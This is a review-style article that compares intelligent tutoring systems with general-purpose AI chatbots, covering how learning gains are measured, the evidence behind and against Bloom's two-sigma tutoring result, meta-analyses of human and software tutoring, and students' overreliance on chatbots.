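# Intelligent tutoring systems and general-purpose AI chatbots: learning gains and student overreliance

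## Tutoring software, chatbots and how learning gains are measured

An intelligent tutoring system (ITS) is software that sets problems, checks a student's work step by step, gives hints and keeps an estimate of what the student knows. Work on these systems began in the late 1960s, and most teach subjects with definite procedures, such as algebra, physics, programming and electrical equipment repair. The best known is the Cognitive Tutor for algebra, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper report in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* that more than 2,600 American schools were using it by 2010.

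A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is a language model that a company offers for any task, without instructions to teach. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, but students can use it without training and without their school buying it. Students now routinely consult chatbots for homework, according to OECD's *How to effectively use generative AI in education* (2026). Tutoring systems and chatbots can help with the same exercise, but in very different ways, as a single algebra problem shows.

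### One problem, two kinds of help

In *Cognitive Tutor Algebra I*, Corbett (2002) describes a problem in which a hot-air balloon at 350 feet is rising at 90 feet per minute while a blimp at 8,500 feet starts to descend at 250 feet per minute. The student has to work out when the blimp will be one mile up, when the two will be at the same height, when the balloon left the ground and when the blimp will land.

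The screen shows an empty worksheet, a graph and a window for solving equations. The student labels the worksheet columns, enters the units and then, using X for time, writes 90X + 350 for the balloon's height and 8500 − 250X for the blimp's. Each entry is a step. The software compares each step with those its model of algebra problem-solving can generate at that point, and immediately accepts or rejects it.

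For the question about the mile, the student converts one mile to 5,280 feet and sets up 5280 = 8500 − 250X. Suppose she then mistakenly subtracts 250 from 8500 and enters 5280 = 8250X. The tutor rejects the line and shows it in red. If the mistake matches a common misconception, the tutor also shows a message, which is brief because the designers wanted students to reflect on their own errors. If she is stuck, she can ask for advice at three levels: a goal, such as "get the X term by itself"; general advice on reaching it, such as "subtract 8,500 from both sides"; and concrete advice for this equation, such as "enter 5280 − 8500 = −250X". A final hint like this, which gives the answer to the step, is called a bottom-out hint. She enters the line, divides by −250 and gets 12.88 minutes.

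Each time a step requires a particular rule of algebra, the software updates the estimated probability that the student has learned that rule, a procedure called knowledge tracing. A skill meter shows her these estimates as bars. When she finishes a problem, the software picks another that gives her the most practice on rules she has not yet mastered, and she stays in that section of the course until she has mastered them all.

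If the same student pastes the same text into a general-purpose chatbot, she usually gets all the answers in a few seconds, with the working shown and without having written an equation herself: the mile takes 12.88 minutes, the airships are level after about 24 minutes, the balloon left the ground just under four minutes ago, and the blimp lands after 34 minutes. The chatbot has no list of algebra rules for tracking how well she knows each one, and she chooses the next problem herself.

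A student can type her own faulty line into a chatbot and ask what is wrong with it. A current model will very likely explain the error well, and explain it again in other words if she asks, but she has to choose to use it this way at every step. *RelianceScope* (2026), a framework for analysing how students rely on chatbots, contrasts older tutoring systems, which use a predefined model of the student and guidance to match, with chatbots, whose open-ended help leaves students far more freedom and responsibility in deciding when to rely on it.

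A generative tutor is a language model that has been instructed, trained or wrapped in software to act as a tutor. It may use the same model as a chatbot. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) made 13 tutors from general-purpose models with very little software and two prompts, one for planning lessons and writing practice problems and one for the live conversation. A generative tutor can therefore differ from a chatbot by little more than a page of instructions. Many generative tutors also have guardrails, which are instructions or software that stop them from handing over answers.

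### The inner loop and the outer loop

VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* describes the many varieties of intelligent tutoring system as running two loops, one inside the other. The outer loop runs once per problem and chooses the next problem. The inner loop runs once per step and helps the student within the current problem.

The inner loop can mark a step right or wrong, comment on the specific error, or hint at what to do next. Hints usually go from weak to strong. For example, when a student using Andes, a physics tutor, cannot draw the acceleration of a descending elevator, the first hints point out that the elevator is slowing down. Later hints give the principle that a slowing object accelerates against its direction of travel, and the last tells the student to draw the arrow straight up. The inner loop also records evidence of what the student knows in a student model,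 which VanLehn calls "a fancy grade book".

Outer loops vary more. Some systems give problems in a fixed order, while others use mastery learning, in which the student must reach a set standard on one unit before starting the next. The Cognitive Tutor matches each problem to the skills a student lacks. In Andes, students pick problems from a menu, usually the ones their instructor has assigned for homework. An adaptive outer loop is therefore common in an ITS but not essential.

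VanLehn's definition of an intelligent tutoring system requires an inner loop. Plenty of educational software has only the outer loop. The student works on paper, types in a final number and learns whether it is right. This is answer-based tutoring, unlike the step-based tutoring in the balloon problem, and researchers generally classify it as computer-aided instruction.

A chatbot only partly fits this scheme. It can provide an inner loop if a student types in her working line by line, but she does not have to show any working. It has no outer loop unless the student or her teacher supplies one. Generative tutors can have both loops. Those in *StudentBench* received the student's mistakes on a preliminary test, used them to choose what to teach, and wrote their own practice problems.

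The older systems can handle only a limited range of tasks because their designers have to work out the acceptable steps in advance. Corbett put the effort at just over 100 hours for each hour of classroom activity. For some tasks, the steps can't be worked out at all. In the talk *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, VanLehn (2012) gave two essay questions as an example. An ITS can help with the content of "Why is the sky blue?", because experts know what a good answer must contain. It can help only with the mechanics of writing for "Why are the blues popular?", because nobody can anticipate the argument. Language models don't have this restriction, which is much of their appeal to people who build tutors. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) contrasts the narrow, rule-based feedback of earlier systems with the open-ended dialogue that language models make possible.

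### Effect sizes

To compare a physics tutor in one college with an algebra tutor in another, researchers need a measure that does not depend on how many marks each test carried. They use the effect size:

effect size = (average score of the tutored group − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of scores

The standard deviation (SD) describes how spread out the scores are. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of students fall within one SD of the average. The two groups rarely have exactly the same spread, so Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, for instance, divide by the average of the two groups' SDs. They use a version of the measure called Hedges' g, which allows a correction for small samples.

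On a hypothetical algebra test, the comparison group averages 60 points out of 100, with a standard deviation (SD) of 15, and the tutored group averages 71.4. The tutored group is ahead by 11.4 points, or 0.76 SD (11.4 ÷ 15).

An effect size can also be turned into a percentile, which is easier to picture. Think of a student exactly in the middle of the comparison group, at the 50th percentile, and ask where she would stand in that group if her score rose by the effect size. On a bell curve the answers are these:

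| Effect size (SD) | Her score on the made-up test | Her new percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 90 | about 98th |
| 0.76 | 71.4 | about 78th |
| 0.31 | 64.7 | about 62nd |
| 0.19 | 62.9 | about 58th |

Benjamin Bloom reported in 1984 that one-to-one tutoring had an effect of 2.0, known as the "two sigma" advantage. VanLehn found average effects of 0.76 for step-based tutoring software and 0.31 for answer-based software, each compared with no tutoring. An effect of 0.19 is much smaller than Bloom's, but it would move a middling student past 8% of her classmates, which is worth having if it costs little.

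How many percentile points a student gains from the same effect size depends on where the student starts. A gain of 0.76 SD takes a student from the 50th percentile to the 78th, but takes one at the 16th only to about the 41st, and a student at the 90th has little room to rise. The effect size also depends on how varied the class is. If the made-up class had an SD of 20 instead of 15, the same gain of 11.4 points would be an effect size of 0.57, even though the students had learned just as much.

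### Compared with what, and on which test?

An effect size depends on what the treatment is compared with. In VanLehn's table, human tutoring has an effect size of 0.79 SD compared with no tutoring, but only 0.21 SD compared with step-based software.

"No tutoring" means different things in different studies. For VanLehn, it meant instruction that covered the same content without a tutor, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How good are computers as tutors?* (2013). In *StudentBench*, where students prepared for the GRE, an American test for graduate-school applicants, the control group spent the hour watching educational videos unrelated to the exam. The students with AI tutors gained 6.15 percentage points more than that group. Some of this advantage may come simply from spending an hour on GRE questions, which a student could also have done with a textbook. The same AI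 tutors came out 0.58 points behind human tutors, a gap small enough for Northcutt and colleagues to call the two equivalent.

Ordinary lessons are an even tougher comparison because they include a teacher. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper pooled studies of school mathematics, nearly all of which compared an ITS with regular classroom teaching, and found average effects of 0.01 to 0.09 SD.

Measured learning gains also depend on the test used. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), a review of 50 controlled evaluations, found a median effect of 0.66 SD, but the result depended heavily on whether the evaluators used a locally developed test or a standardised one. In one evaluation of the Cognitive Tutor, its students were 0.22 SD ahead of their peers on average, but only 0.02 SD ahead on the statewide standardised test. Corbett reports a similar pattern for the algebra course, with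 scores about 100% higher on tests of problem solving and of reasoning with graphs, tables and equations, and about 15% higher on standardised assessments.

Part of the reason is that a test developers write for their own course covers what the course taught, while a standardised test also covers much that it didn't. Students may also score higher on the developers' test because they are familiar with the software's style of question, and the standardised test may contain too few relevant items to detect a real gain. An effect size is hard to interpret without knowing which test and comparison group were used.

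### Assisted work is not evidence of learning

The student also has to take the test alone, a condition that chatbots have made much more pressing. Assisted performance, the quality of work done while the tutor or chatbot is available, measures the student and the software together. The student who pasted in the balloon problem could hand in a perfect worksheet whether or not she can set up an equation. Finding out whether she can requires an unassisted test, taken with the software switched off.

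Students' performance with AI and their later performance without it can move in opposite directions. OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* (2026) cites a field experiment in Türkiye in which access to the language model GPT-4 raised students' performance by 48% with the standard interface and by 127% with a tutoring version. Once access ended, students did 17% worse. This drop applied to the standard version, although OECD's summary reads as though it applied to both. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which describes the same experiment, reports that the tutoring version's safeguards softened the loss. The 127% improvement in assisted work therefore came with no demonstrated improvement in unassisted work.

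Overreliance means letting software do work that the student was meant to learn from. In an exercise on writing equations, for example, a student who asks a chatbot to check an equation she has written is relying on it, but she is overrelying if she has it write the equations for her.

"Gaming the system" is an older term from research on tutoring software. It means exploiting a tutor's hints and feedback to get correct answers and advance, instead of thinking about the material. In the balloon problem, a student could do this by typing one number after another until the red disappears, or by clicking straight through to the bottom-out hint and copying it.

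Students found those tricks in software designed to limit access to answers and make students work for them. A general-purpose chatbot gives the answer to anyone who asks. Unless someone adds them, it also lacks the step-by-step checking and problem selection that students had in the earlier studies. It is therefore unclear whether the gains and warnings from those studies apply to a model that wasn't built to teach.

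## Bloom's two-sigma result and what later studies left of it

In 1984 Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, published his two-sigma figure for tutoring in an essay, "The 2 Sigma Problem". He took it as proof that most students could learn far more than they usually did. No school system could afford a tutor for every child, so the problem in his title was to find cheaper methods that were nearly as effective. Builders of teaching software have used his figure as a target ever since, although the essay wasn't about computers.

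The best-known graph in Bloom's paper shows the scores of tutored students as a smooth curve far to the right of everyone else's. Paul von Hippel of the University of Texas at Austin points out in *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024) that Bloom drew the graph by hand to illustrate a two-sigma effect and did not fit it to data. Bloom also printed a table of teaching methods with tutoring at the top, at 2.00 SD. He said he had adapted the table from a paper by Herb Walberg, but Walberg's figure for tutoring was 0.40. Bloom kept the 0.40, relabelled it as the effect of "peer and cross-age remedial tutoring", and took the 2.00 from the dissertations of two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke.

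### Six small experiments

Anania and Burke ran six experiments between them. They randomly assigned American 4th, 5th and 8th graders, roughly 9 to 14 years old, to an ordinary class, a mastery-learning class or tutoring. The younger students learned probability and the 8th graders learned cartography. They picked these topics because they were new to the students. The teaching lasted three weeks. No More Marking's *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading*, which draws on one of the two dissertations, reports eleven 40-minute lessons, with a test straight afterwards.

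According to Lumen Learning's *In Pursuit of the Holy Grail*, one teacher taught 25 to 30 students in the ordinary class. The students took a quiz at the end of each unit and moved on whatever their score. The mastery class had the same kind of lessons, but students who scored below 80% had to review the unit and take another quiz. The tutored students did not attend class. Undergraduates training to be teachers taught them everything, quizzed them, and made them correct and retake what they had failed.

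Only one of the six experiments used one-to-one tutoring. VanLehn, who went back to the dissertations for his 2011 review, identifies it as Anania's third in a passage quoted by the blog Isegoria. In the other five, each tutor worked with three students, in two cases because the experimenters couldn't recruit enough undergraduates, according to No More Marking. The one-to-one experiment produced an effect of 1.95 SD, and the effects for groups of three were also close to 2.0. The experiments weren't designed to compare group sizes, but the similar results weaken the case for citing them as evidence for a private tutor.

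### What came with the tutor

Students in the mastery class had the retakes but no tutor, so their results help separate the effect of tutoring from the effect of the retakes. Kulik and Fletcher, in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, and Olney, D'Mello and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors*, both subtract the mastery class's gain from the tutored students' gain, but they start from slightly different figures.

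| Account | Mastery class over ordinary class (SD) | Tutoring with mastery over ordinary class (SD) | Left for the tutor (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VanLehn | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Von Hippel | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Olney and colleagues | 1.06 | 1.91 | 0.85 |
| Kulik and Fletcher | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

About half of the two-sigma gain, then, came from mastery learning, assuming the effects of mastery learning and tutoring simply add up. The experiments can't confirm that assumption because neither dissertation tested tutoring alone, as Kulik and Fletcher note.

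Bloom knew about the extra quizzes and corrections but wrote that the need for corrective work under tutoring was "very small". Anania's data contradict this. Her tutored students scored 11 percentage points higher on the retake than on the first quiz in week one, 20 in week two and 30 in week three. Burke reported that feedback and retesting gave tutored students about an hour more teaching a week than the ordinary class. If his lessons followed the schedule of eleven 40-minute sessions, that is roughly 40% more time.

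VanLehn has another explanation for the half of the effect attributed to tutoring. Citing Anania, he writes that the mastery classes had to reach 80% on each unit test while the tutored students had to reach 90%, and that this "alone could account for" the tutors' advantage. Von Hippel, who read the same dissertations, reports that the threshold was 80% for Anania's tutored students and 90% for Burke's. If he is right, Anania's tutored students and mastery classes had to meet the same standard, and VanLehn's explanation fails for the only experiment with one-to-one tutoring.

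The explanation also requires a ten-point increase in the mastery standard to raise achievement by a whole standard deviation, which looks unlikely. Olney and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which raising the standard from 80% to 90% had virtually no effect on learning. According to Nintil's long review, *On Bloom's two sigma problem*, a 1990 meta-analysis shows a benefit from stricter standards, but mostly between studies that required 81–90% and studies that required more. The stricter standard, if there was one, probably explains a small part of the gap.

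The tutors' training may explain more. Bloom's tutors were undergraduates with a week's preparation, not the master teachers they are reputed to be. They learned to work step by step, summarise often, ask leading questions and manage corrections, which Burke thought was perhaps the most important part. Anania and Burke could have measured the effect of this training by also giving it to some of the class teachers. They gave it to none, so their results can't separate the effect of good teaching technique from the benefit of having only one to three students.

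Finally, the tests made large effects easier to get because they covered a small topic that the students had known nothing about three weeks earlier. In a 1982 meta-analysis, Cohen, Kulik and Kulik found that tutoring raised scores by 0.84 SD on tests written by the experimenters and by 0.27 SD on standardised ones. The 0.8 to 1.0 SD left for Bloom's tutors is therefore about normal for tests of their kind. The effect of mastery learning shrinks proportionally more, with Nintil giving 0.5 SD on tests by teachers or experimenters and 0.08 SD on standardised tests. Adding 0.27 and 0.08 gives a very rough estimate of about a third of a standard deviation for tutoring and mastery learning combined on a broad test.

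The measured gain also depends on how soon after tutoring students are tested. Olney and colleagues had biology experts with no special skill in tutoring teach 34 American tenth graders over nine weeks. The students were 0.66 SD ahead on tests taken right after the sessions and 0.39 SD ahead one to two weeks later. No More Marking complains that nobody knows whether the gains in Bloom's experiments lasted.

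### Defending tutoring without the two sigmas

Von Hippel expected Bloom's experiments to be weak but found them well designed, though small. He accepts that the tutored students finished two standard deviations ahead, but rejects the idea that tutoring in general has an effect that large. He argues that Bloom's students benefited from a mixture of tutoring, extra time, retesting and techniques the tutors were trained in, and that the tutoring replaced their lessons, whereas most tutoring programmes supplement them. Cohen, Kulik and Kulik had found tutoring about 50% more effective when it replaced class teaching. Von Hippel estimates that an intense, well-designed programme typically raises scores on a broad test by about one third of a standard deviation.

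Matthew Steinberg replied in Education Next's *To Address Pandemic Learning Loss, Evidence Points to Tutoring*. He calls Bloom's claim "a vast overstatement" but argues that tutoring still beats the alternatives, with an average effect of 0.29 SD, compared with 0.13 to 0.20 for smaller classes, 0.08 to 0.09 for summer school and 0.05 for a longer school day or year. Steinberg directs research at Accelerate, an organisation that wants to expand tutoring, so he has a stake in the answer. But Loeb and Robinson, in *Tutoring*, make much the same case with averages of 0.29 to 0.37 SD. Their disagreement with von Hippel is small, since all of them arrive at estimates near 0.3 SD. It is harder to say whether schools can get 0.3 SD from the programmes they actually run.

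### Average effects of human tutoring

Cohen, Kulik and Kulik pooled 65 studies in which the tutors were schoolchildren, according to *Cross-Age Tutoring*, a later review. The review puts the effects at 0.29 SD in reading and 0.60 SD in mathematics. Von Hippel gives the overall average as 0.33 SD, while Kulik, who worked on the original analysis, gives 0.40 SD. Only one of the 65 studies found a two-sigma effect, a 1972 dissertation in which 32 students were tutored.

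VanLehn's much higher figure of 0.79 SD comes from ten studies, including Anania's one-to-one experiment. Without hers it falls to 0.68. VanLehn's later chapter, *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, describes how tutors achieve this, and most of it is mundane. They rarely work out the misconception behind an error, they tend to follow a fixed sequence of tasks from easy to hard, and their students seldom ask searching questions. VanLehn thinks tutoring works because tutors keep students engaged, adjust their help as a skill develops, give feedback and, where they control the pace, can make sure students master a skill before moving on. If he is right, a computer tutor doesn't need a brilliant teacher's insight to match most human tutors.

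School tutoring programmes produce smaller effects. *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2024) pooled 89 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.288 SD, with similar results in literacy (0.290) and mathematics (0.268). The 2020 working version reported 0.37, which still circulates. Effects were largest when tutors were teachers or teaching assistants, when sessions took place during school and at least three days a week, and when students were young.

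*What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024), which the *Review of Educational Research* published in June 2026, is the largest collection. It pooled 265 randomised trials of human tutoring and found an average effect of 0.42 SD. Effects varied widely, with a prediction interval (the range in which a new programme's effect would probably fall) from −0.31 to 1.16 SD.

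The top 2.5% of estimates in this collection exceed two sigma, running from 2.24 to 8.06 SD. According to Nintil, tutoring in general is unlikely to come near Bloom's figure, but the best tutors can probably reach it. These estimates are weak evidence that the best tutors can, because it is not believable that a tutor improved children's reading or mathematics by 8 SD, and Kraft and colleagues treat the whole group as outliers. Removing these outliers along with the bottom 2.5% lowers the average only to 0.38 SD.

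### Tutoring in large programmes

What lowers the average much more is the size of the programme. Kraft and colleagues found these effects across all their trials:

| Students offered tutoring | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 0.55 |
| 100 to 399 | 0.32 |
| 400 to 999 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.14 |

By comparison, excluding researcher-designed tests lowered the average by only 0.07 SD. For American programmes and standardised tests, the combination that matters most to American school officials, Kraft and colleagues estimated gains of 0.21 SD for programmes with 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD for larger ones. The 0.16 figure is shaky because only nine trials in the whole collection had 1,000 or more tutored students.

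Part of the decline may come from how effect sizes are calculated, since small programmes often choose students with similar scores, which inflates the effect size. Researchers may also leave disappointing small studies unpublished, although Kraft and colleagues found mixed evidence of that. Larger programmes are also less effective because they assign more students to each tutor, provide fewer hours of tutoring, reach students who have less to gain, and are harder to run well. Programmes that kept to recommended practices lost less of their effect as they grew.

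After the pandemic, governments tried tutoring on a scale few of the trials had covered. Kraft and colleagues describe the results, which come from non-randomised comparisons. In Nashville, where the programme had grown to over 4,000 students, reading scores rose by 0.09 SD and mathematics scores did not rise. England's younger students gained 0.06 SD in mathematics and 0.03 in English from the National Tutoring Programme, while those in years 10 and 11 gained nothing measurable. Auditors in the Australian state of Victoria found no significant effect. Kraft, who had earlier called for a national expansion of tutoring, told The Hechinger Report that he hadn't paid enough attention to whether the earlier programmes resembled tutoring at this scale.

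A large randomised trial has since produced similar numbers. The University of Chicago Education Lab and the research organisation MDRC studied tutoring in eight large American school districts in 2023–24. The trial compared 9,000 students assigned to tutoring with 11,000 who were not, according to The Hechinger Report. THE Journal's *You've Paid for Tutoring. Here's How to Make Sure It Works* (2025) reports gains of 0.06 to 0.09 SD on standardised tests, or one to two months of learning.

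The smaller gains seem to be mainly due to too little tutoring. Each minute appeared to help as much as in the older studies, but students got far fewer minutes than planned. University of Chicago Education Lab (2025) concluded that this was "far short" of what the method needs. The intensive tutoring studied in earlier research involves at least three sessions a week and about 50 hours in a semester, which Education Week (2025) says schools often struggle to provide.

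Two tutoring programs in Chicago show how much results depend on program design. Around 2010 the city paid private companies to tutor disadvantaged students, and von Hippel reports an effect of 0.06 SD. Students across the four districts in that evaluation averaged half an hour a week with a tutor. Later, some of the city's most disadvantaged high schools brought in Saga Education, which trains tutors for 100 hours and has each one teach two students at a time for 45 minutes a day. Mathematics scores rose by 0.16 to 0.37 SD, at a cost of $3,500 to $4,300 per student per year.

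### What a new tutor has to match

People in the technology business still cite Bloom's two-sigma figure, although the evidence for it has weakened. In 2001 Corbett claimed that cognitive tutors were "solving the two sigma problem". Sal Khan, founder of the online teaching organisation Khan Academy, reproduced Bloom's hand-drawn graph in a 2023 talk called "The Two Sigma Solution", which promoted his AI tutor, Khanmigo. Kraft and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg has also cited the figure, and No More Marking reports that researchers at the World Bank have done so too. Von Hippel thinks it is rash to promise two-sigma gains from AI when human tutors have so rarely produced them.

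A fairer benchmark depends on the test and the size of the programme. On narrow tests, or tests taken straight after a session, human tutors have raised scores by roughly 0.65 to 0.85 SD, so an AI tutor that raises them by 0.8 SD in those conditions has done about as well as a person. On broad tests of reading or mathematics, 0.3 SD is a good result for an intensive programme. For a programme with thousands of students, anything above 0.1 SD would beat most recent results.

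The benchmark also varies with age and subject. The American Institute for Boys and Men reports average effects of 0.41 SD before first grade and 0.13 SD in grades 6 to 11, mostly because literacy tutoring is less effective for older students. Mathematics may not follow that pattern, because Kraft and colleagues found their largest mathematics effect, 0.55 SD, in high schools, although from only 13 estimates.

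Khanmigo was also far cheaper than Saga, costing $99 a year when von Hippel wrote, a small fraction of Saga's price. He would consider a gain of a third of a standard deviation on a broad test "a huge triumph" if software could deliver it cheaply to large numbers of students. Software could also provide the tutoring time that the large programmes lacked, as long as students spent it working on the material.

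## Effect sizes measured for intelligent tutoring systems

Five reviews published between 2011 and 2016 pooled evaluations of intelligent tutoring systems to estimate how much students learn from them. VanLehn wrote the first (2011), and Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper wrote two, on school mathematics (2013) and on college students (2014). *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes*, by Ma, Adesope and colleagues (2014), is the largest, combining 107 comparisons involving 14,321 students. Kulik and Fletcher's *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016) came last.

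Their averages run from 0.01 to 0.76 SD, or from no effect to about what VanLehn found for human tutors.

| Review | What it pooled | Compared with | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VanLehn, 2011 | 28 comparisons of step-based tutors and 26 of substep-based tutors | The same content without a tutor | 0.76 and 0.40 |
| Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, 2013 | 31 samples in school mathematics | Ordinary lessons | 0.01 to 0.09 |
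| Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, 2014 | 39 studies in colleges | Anything from no teaching to human tutors | 0.35 |
| Ma and colleagues, 2014 | 107 comparisons, all ages and subjects | Any other form of teaching | 0.41 |
| Kulik and Fletcher, 2016 | 50 evaluations, all ages and subjects | Conventional teaching | 0.66 (median) |

The reviewers drew on many of the same evaluations. Their averages differ largely because they chose to count different comparison groups, test results and trials.

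### The choice of comparison group

VanLehn included only experiments in which both groups studied the same content, so that only the tutoring differed. This rule excluded every study of the Cognitive Tutor, because its students also had a different textbook and different classroom activities. According to Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, he also took only the largest effect from each study. This raises his average, because an experiment that found effects of 0.2 and 0.8 SD on two tests would count as 0.8.

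VanLehn's best-known comparison is between effect sizes of 0.76 for step-based tutors and 0.31 for software that checks only final answers. The 0.31 comes from an older review of 165 studies, so the two figures describe separate bodies of research. VanLehn found only two experiments that compared the two approaches directly. Step-based tutoring had an average advantage of 0.40 SD, and only one of the two results was statistically reliable. Step-based tutoring is probably better, but the direct evidence is limited.

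VanLehn found an average effect of only 0.40 SD for substep-based tutors, which go into the reasoning behind a step, for instance by asking a student which principle an equation came from. This was surprising because more detailed help should work at least as well as less detailed help. Kulik and Fletcher traced the low figure to the comparison groups. In several of the experiments, the untutored students read a text made from the tutor's own explanations or watched recordings of other students being tutored. Six reports of this kind had an average effect of just 0.18 SD, so the conversation with the tutor added little to the explanations it contained. When the comparison group had conventional teaching, the effects were 0.63 SD for substep-based tutors and 0.60 SD for step-based tutors.

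Ma and colleagues were less strict about content and stricter about software. They required a system to model several aspects of a student's knowledge or state of mind and to adapt its teaching to that model. Answer-based software could qualify if it did this. They accepted any comparison group that received some teaching, and pooled the studies with untaught groups separately. Their results show how much the comparison matters:

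| Students without the ITS had | Comparisons | Advantage of the ITS (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 9 | 1.23 |
| Other educational software | 15 | 0.57 |
| A teacher and a large group | 66 | 0.44 |
| A textbook or workbook | 17 | 0.36 |
| A human tutor and a small group | 4 | 0.05 |
| A human tutor to themselves | 5 | −0.11 |

Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's review of studies with college students, as Kulik and Fletcher summarise it, shows a similar pattern, with effects of 0.86 SD against no instruction, 0.37 SD against conventional teaching and −0.25 SD against human tutors. A reviewer could therefore change the average considerably with the same software by including more studies that use one of these comparisons.

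Even the figure of 0.44 against ordinary teaching may not be entirely due to the software. Ma and colleagues point out that people who build a tutoring system usually plan its goals, materials and exercises much more carefully than a teacher can for an ordinary lesson. Such planning might have improved the ordinary lesson too. The average effect was also smaller in studies that assigned students at random (0.31 SD) than in non-randomised studies that made no allowance for initial differences between the groups (0.54 SD).

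### Tutoring software against human tutors

In three reviews, the average difference between ITSs and human tutors favours the human tutor, so a small human advantage fits the evidence at least as well as a tie. Ma and colleagues found no reliable difference between an ITS and an individual human tutor, which has encouraged the view that the two are equally good. But their result rests on five comparisons with 404 students, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.31 SD in the human tutor's favour to 0.10 SD in the software's. The college review's average of −0.25 comes from three studies and is not reliable either. VanLehn put human tutors 0.21 SD ahead of step-based software in ten comparisons, three of which were reliable.

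The biology trial by Olney and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its human tutors, also tested a software tutor called Guru. They ran the trial in the autumn of 2011 and published it in 2025. Guru teaches high-school biology through an animated character that explains a topic, asks questions and has the student write a summary. The student then fills in diagrams and answers further questions on whatever the summary left out. The designers modelled Guru on about 50 hours of sessions by ten expert tutors.

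The students, who all had the same biology teacher, alternated weekly between Guru and a human tutor. The human tutors were biology undergraduates or recent graduates with a day's training, and they taught groups of two to four. Each session lasted about 35 minutes and covered a topic from the previous week's lessons. The researchers also tested the students on topics they had studied only in class. The students got these percentages of the questions right:

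| How students learned the topic | Before the session | Straight after | One to two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class and Guru | 41% | 64% | 55% |
| Class and a human tutor | 43% | 63% | 56% |
| Class only | 44% | 49% | 40% |

Compared with topics covered only in class, Guru had an effect of 0.50 SD immediately after the session and 0.45 SD on the delayed test. The human tutors' effects were 0.44 and 0.47 SD. Olney and colleagues give more prominence to effects of 0.71 and 0.36 for Guru and 0.66 and 0.39 for the human tutors, but these measure students' improvement on their own earlier scores, not their lead over a comparison group.

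The lasting advantage is encouraging, because many evaluations test students only once. However, students got 35 more minutes of teaching on the tutored topics than on the others, which may explain some of the gain. A researcher also sat in the room to keep students working, which few schools could arrange. With only 34 students, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference between Guru and the human tutors.

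### Course tests and standardised tests

Kulik and Fletcher searched about 550 reports and kept 50. They required a conventionally taught comparison group, at least 30 minutes of tutoring, and groups whose starting scores differed by less than half a standard deviation. They excluded tests that reused questions from the teaching materials and results from trials with serious technical or administrative failures.

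Students with an ITS did better in 46 of the 50 evaluations. The median effect was 0.66 SD, and the average fell to 0.50 when larger studies counted for more. What mattered most was who had written the test:

| Test | Evaluations | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Written locally for the evaluation | 38 | 0.73 |
| Both kinds | 3 | 0.45 |
| Standardised | 9 | 0.13 |

Among evaluations that used the same kind of test, Kulik and Fletcher found no reliable difference in effect size by subject, students' age, course length or any other feature they examined. But seven of the nine evaluations with standardised tests were of the Cognitive Tutor, mostly in large school trials. The effect size of 0.13 for standardised tests may therefore be due as much to the use of one product in ordinary schools as to the type of test.

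Studies that gave the same students both local and standardised tests avoid this problem. Kulik and Fletcher describe three, all of the Cognitive Tutor or its forerunner. In a study of ninth graders in Pittsburgh, the effect was 0.99 SD on the local tests and 0.36 on the standardised ones. Later evaluations found effects of 0.71 on local tests and 0.18 on standardised tests for seventh graders, and 0.28 and 0.13 for eighth graders. The effect was larger on the local tests in all three studies, though not by much in the last.

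Ma and colleagues found a smaller gap. Their average effect was 0.42 SD on standardised tests and 0.41 on tests made by researchers. When they used a statistical model that gives large studies much more weight, the averages were 0.27 and 0.40. Their 19 comparisons with standardised tests may include a wider range of software and subjects, so not every ITS may lose four fifths of its effect on a standardised test. The evidence of a large drop is much stronger for algebra software in schools.

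Kulik and Fletcher recommend using both local and standardised tests. The early algebra tutor was designed to teach problem solving, which multiple-choice tests hardly covered. Kulik and Fletcher argue that it did so without harming the skills those tests did cover. This is a fair defence of local tests, but it doesn't help a school that buys the software to raise its standardised scores.

Kulik and Fletcher also argue that tutoring systems have overtaken human tutors, whose typical effect they put at 0.4 SD. This comparison doesn't account for the type of test used. Olney and colleagues compared the software's effects with those that Cohen, Kulik and Kulik found for child tutors on the same type of test. The software's effect was smaller both on researchers' own tests (0.73 against 0.84) and on standardised ones (0.13 against 0.27).

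Two evaluations in the review approached or passed Bloom's two sigmas. Both tested the Digital Tutor, which the US military research agency DARPA commissioned to train Navy computer technicians. Kulik and Fletcher report effects of 1.97 and 3.18 SD over standard classroom courses that lasted about twice as long. The trials had only 40 and 24 participants, and Fletcher was an author of both evaluations. The training was a full course of 8 or 16 weeks, which is far more time than a weekly hour in a school computer room. The results suggest that software can produce very large gains in the right setting, but no school trial in the review came close to them.

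### The near-zero result in school mathematics

Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper reached the least favourable conclusion. Their 2013 review covered 26 reports on mathematics from kindergarten to the end of high school, and counted course grades and pass rates as well as tests. Thirty-one samples compared tutoring systems with ordinary lessons, and 20 of these evaluated the Cognitive Tutor. The average effect was 0.05 or 0.09 SD, depending on the statistical model. It was 0.01 SD when they used only results that accounted for initial differences between students.

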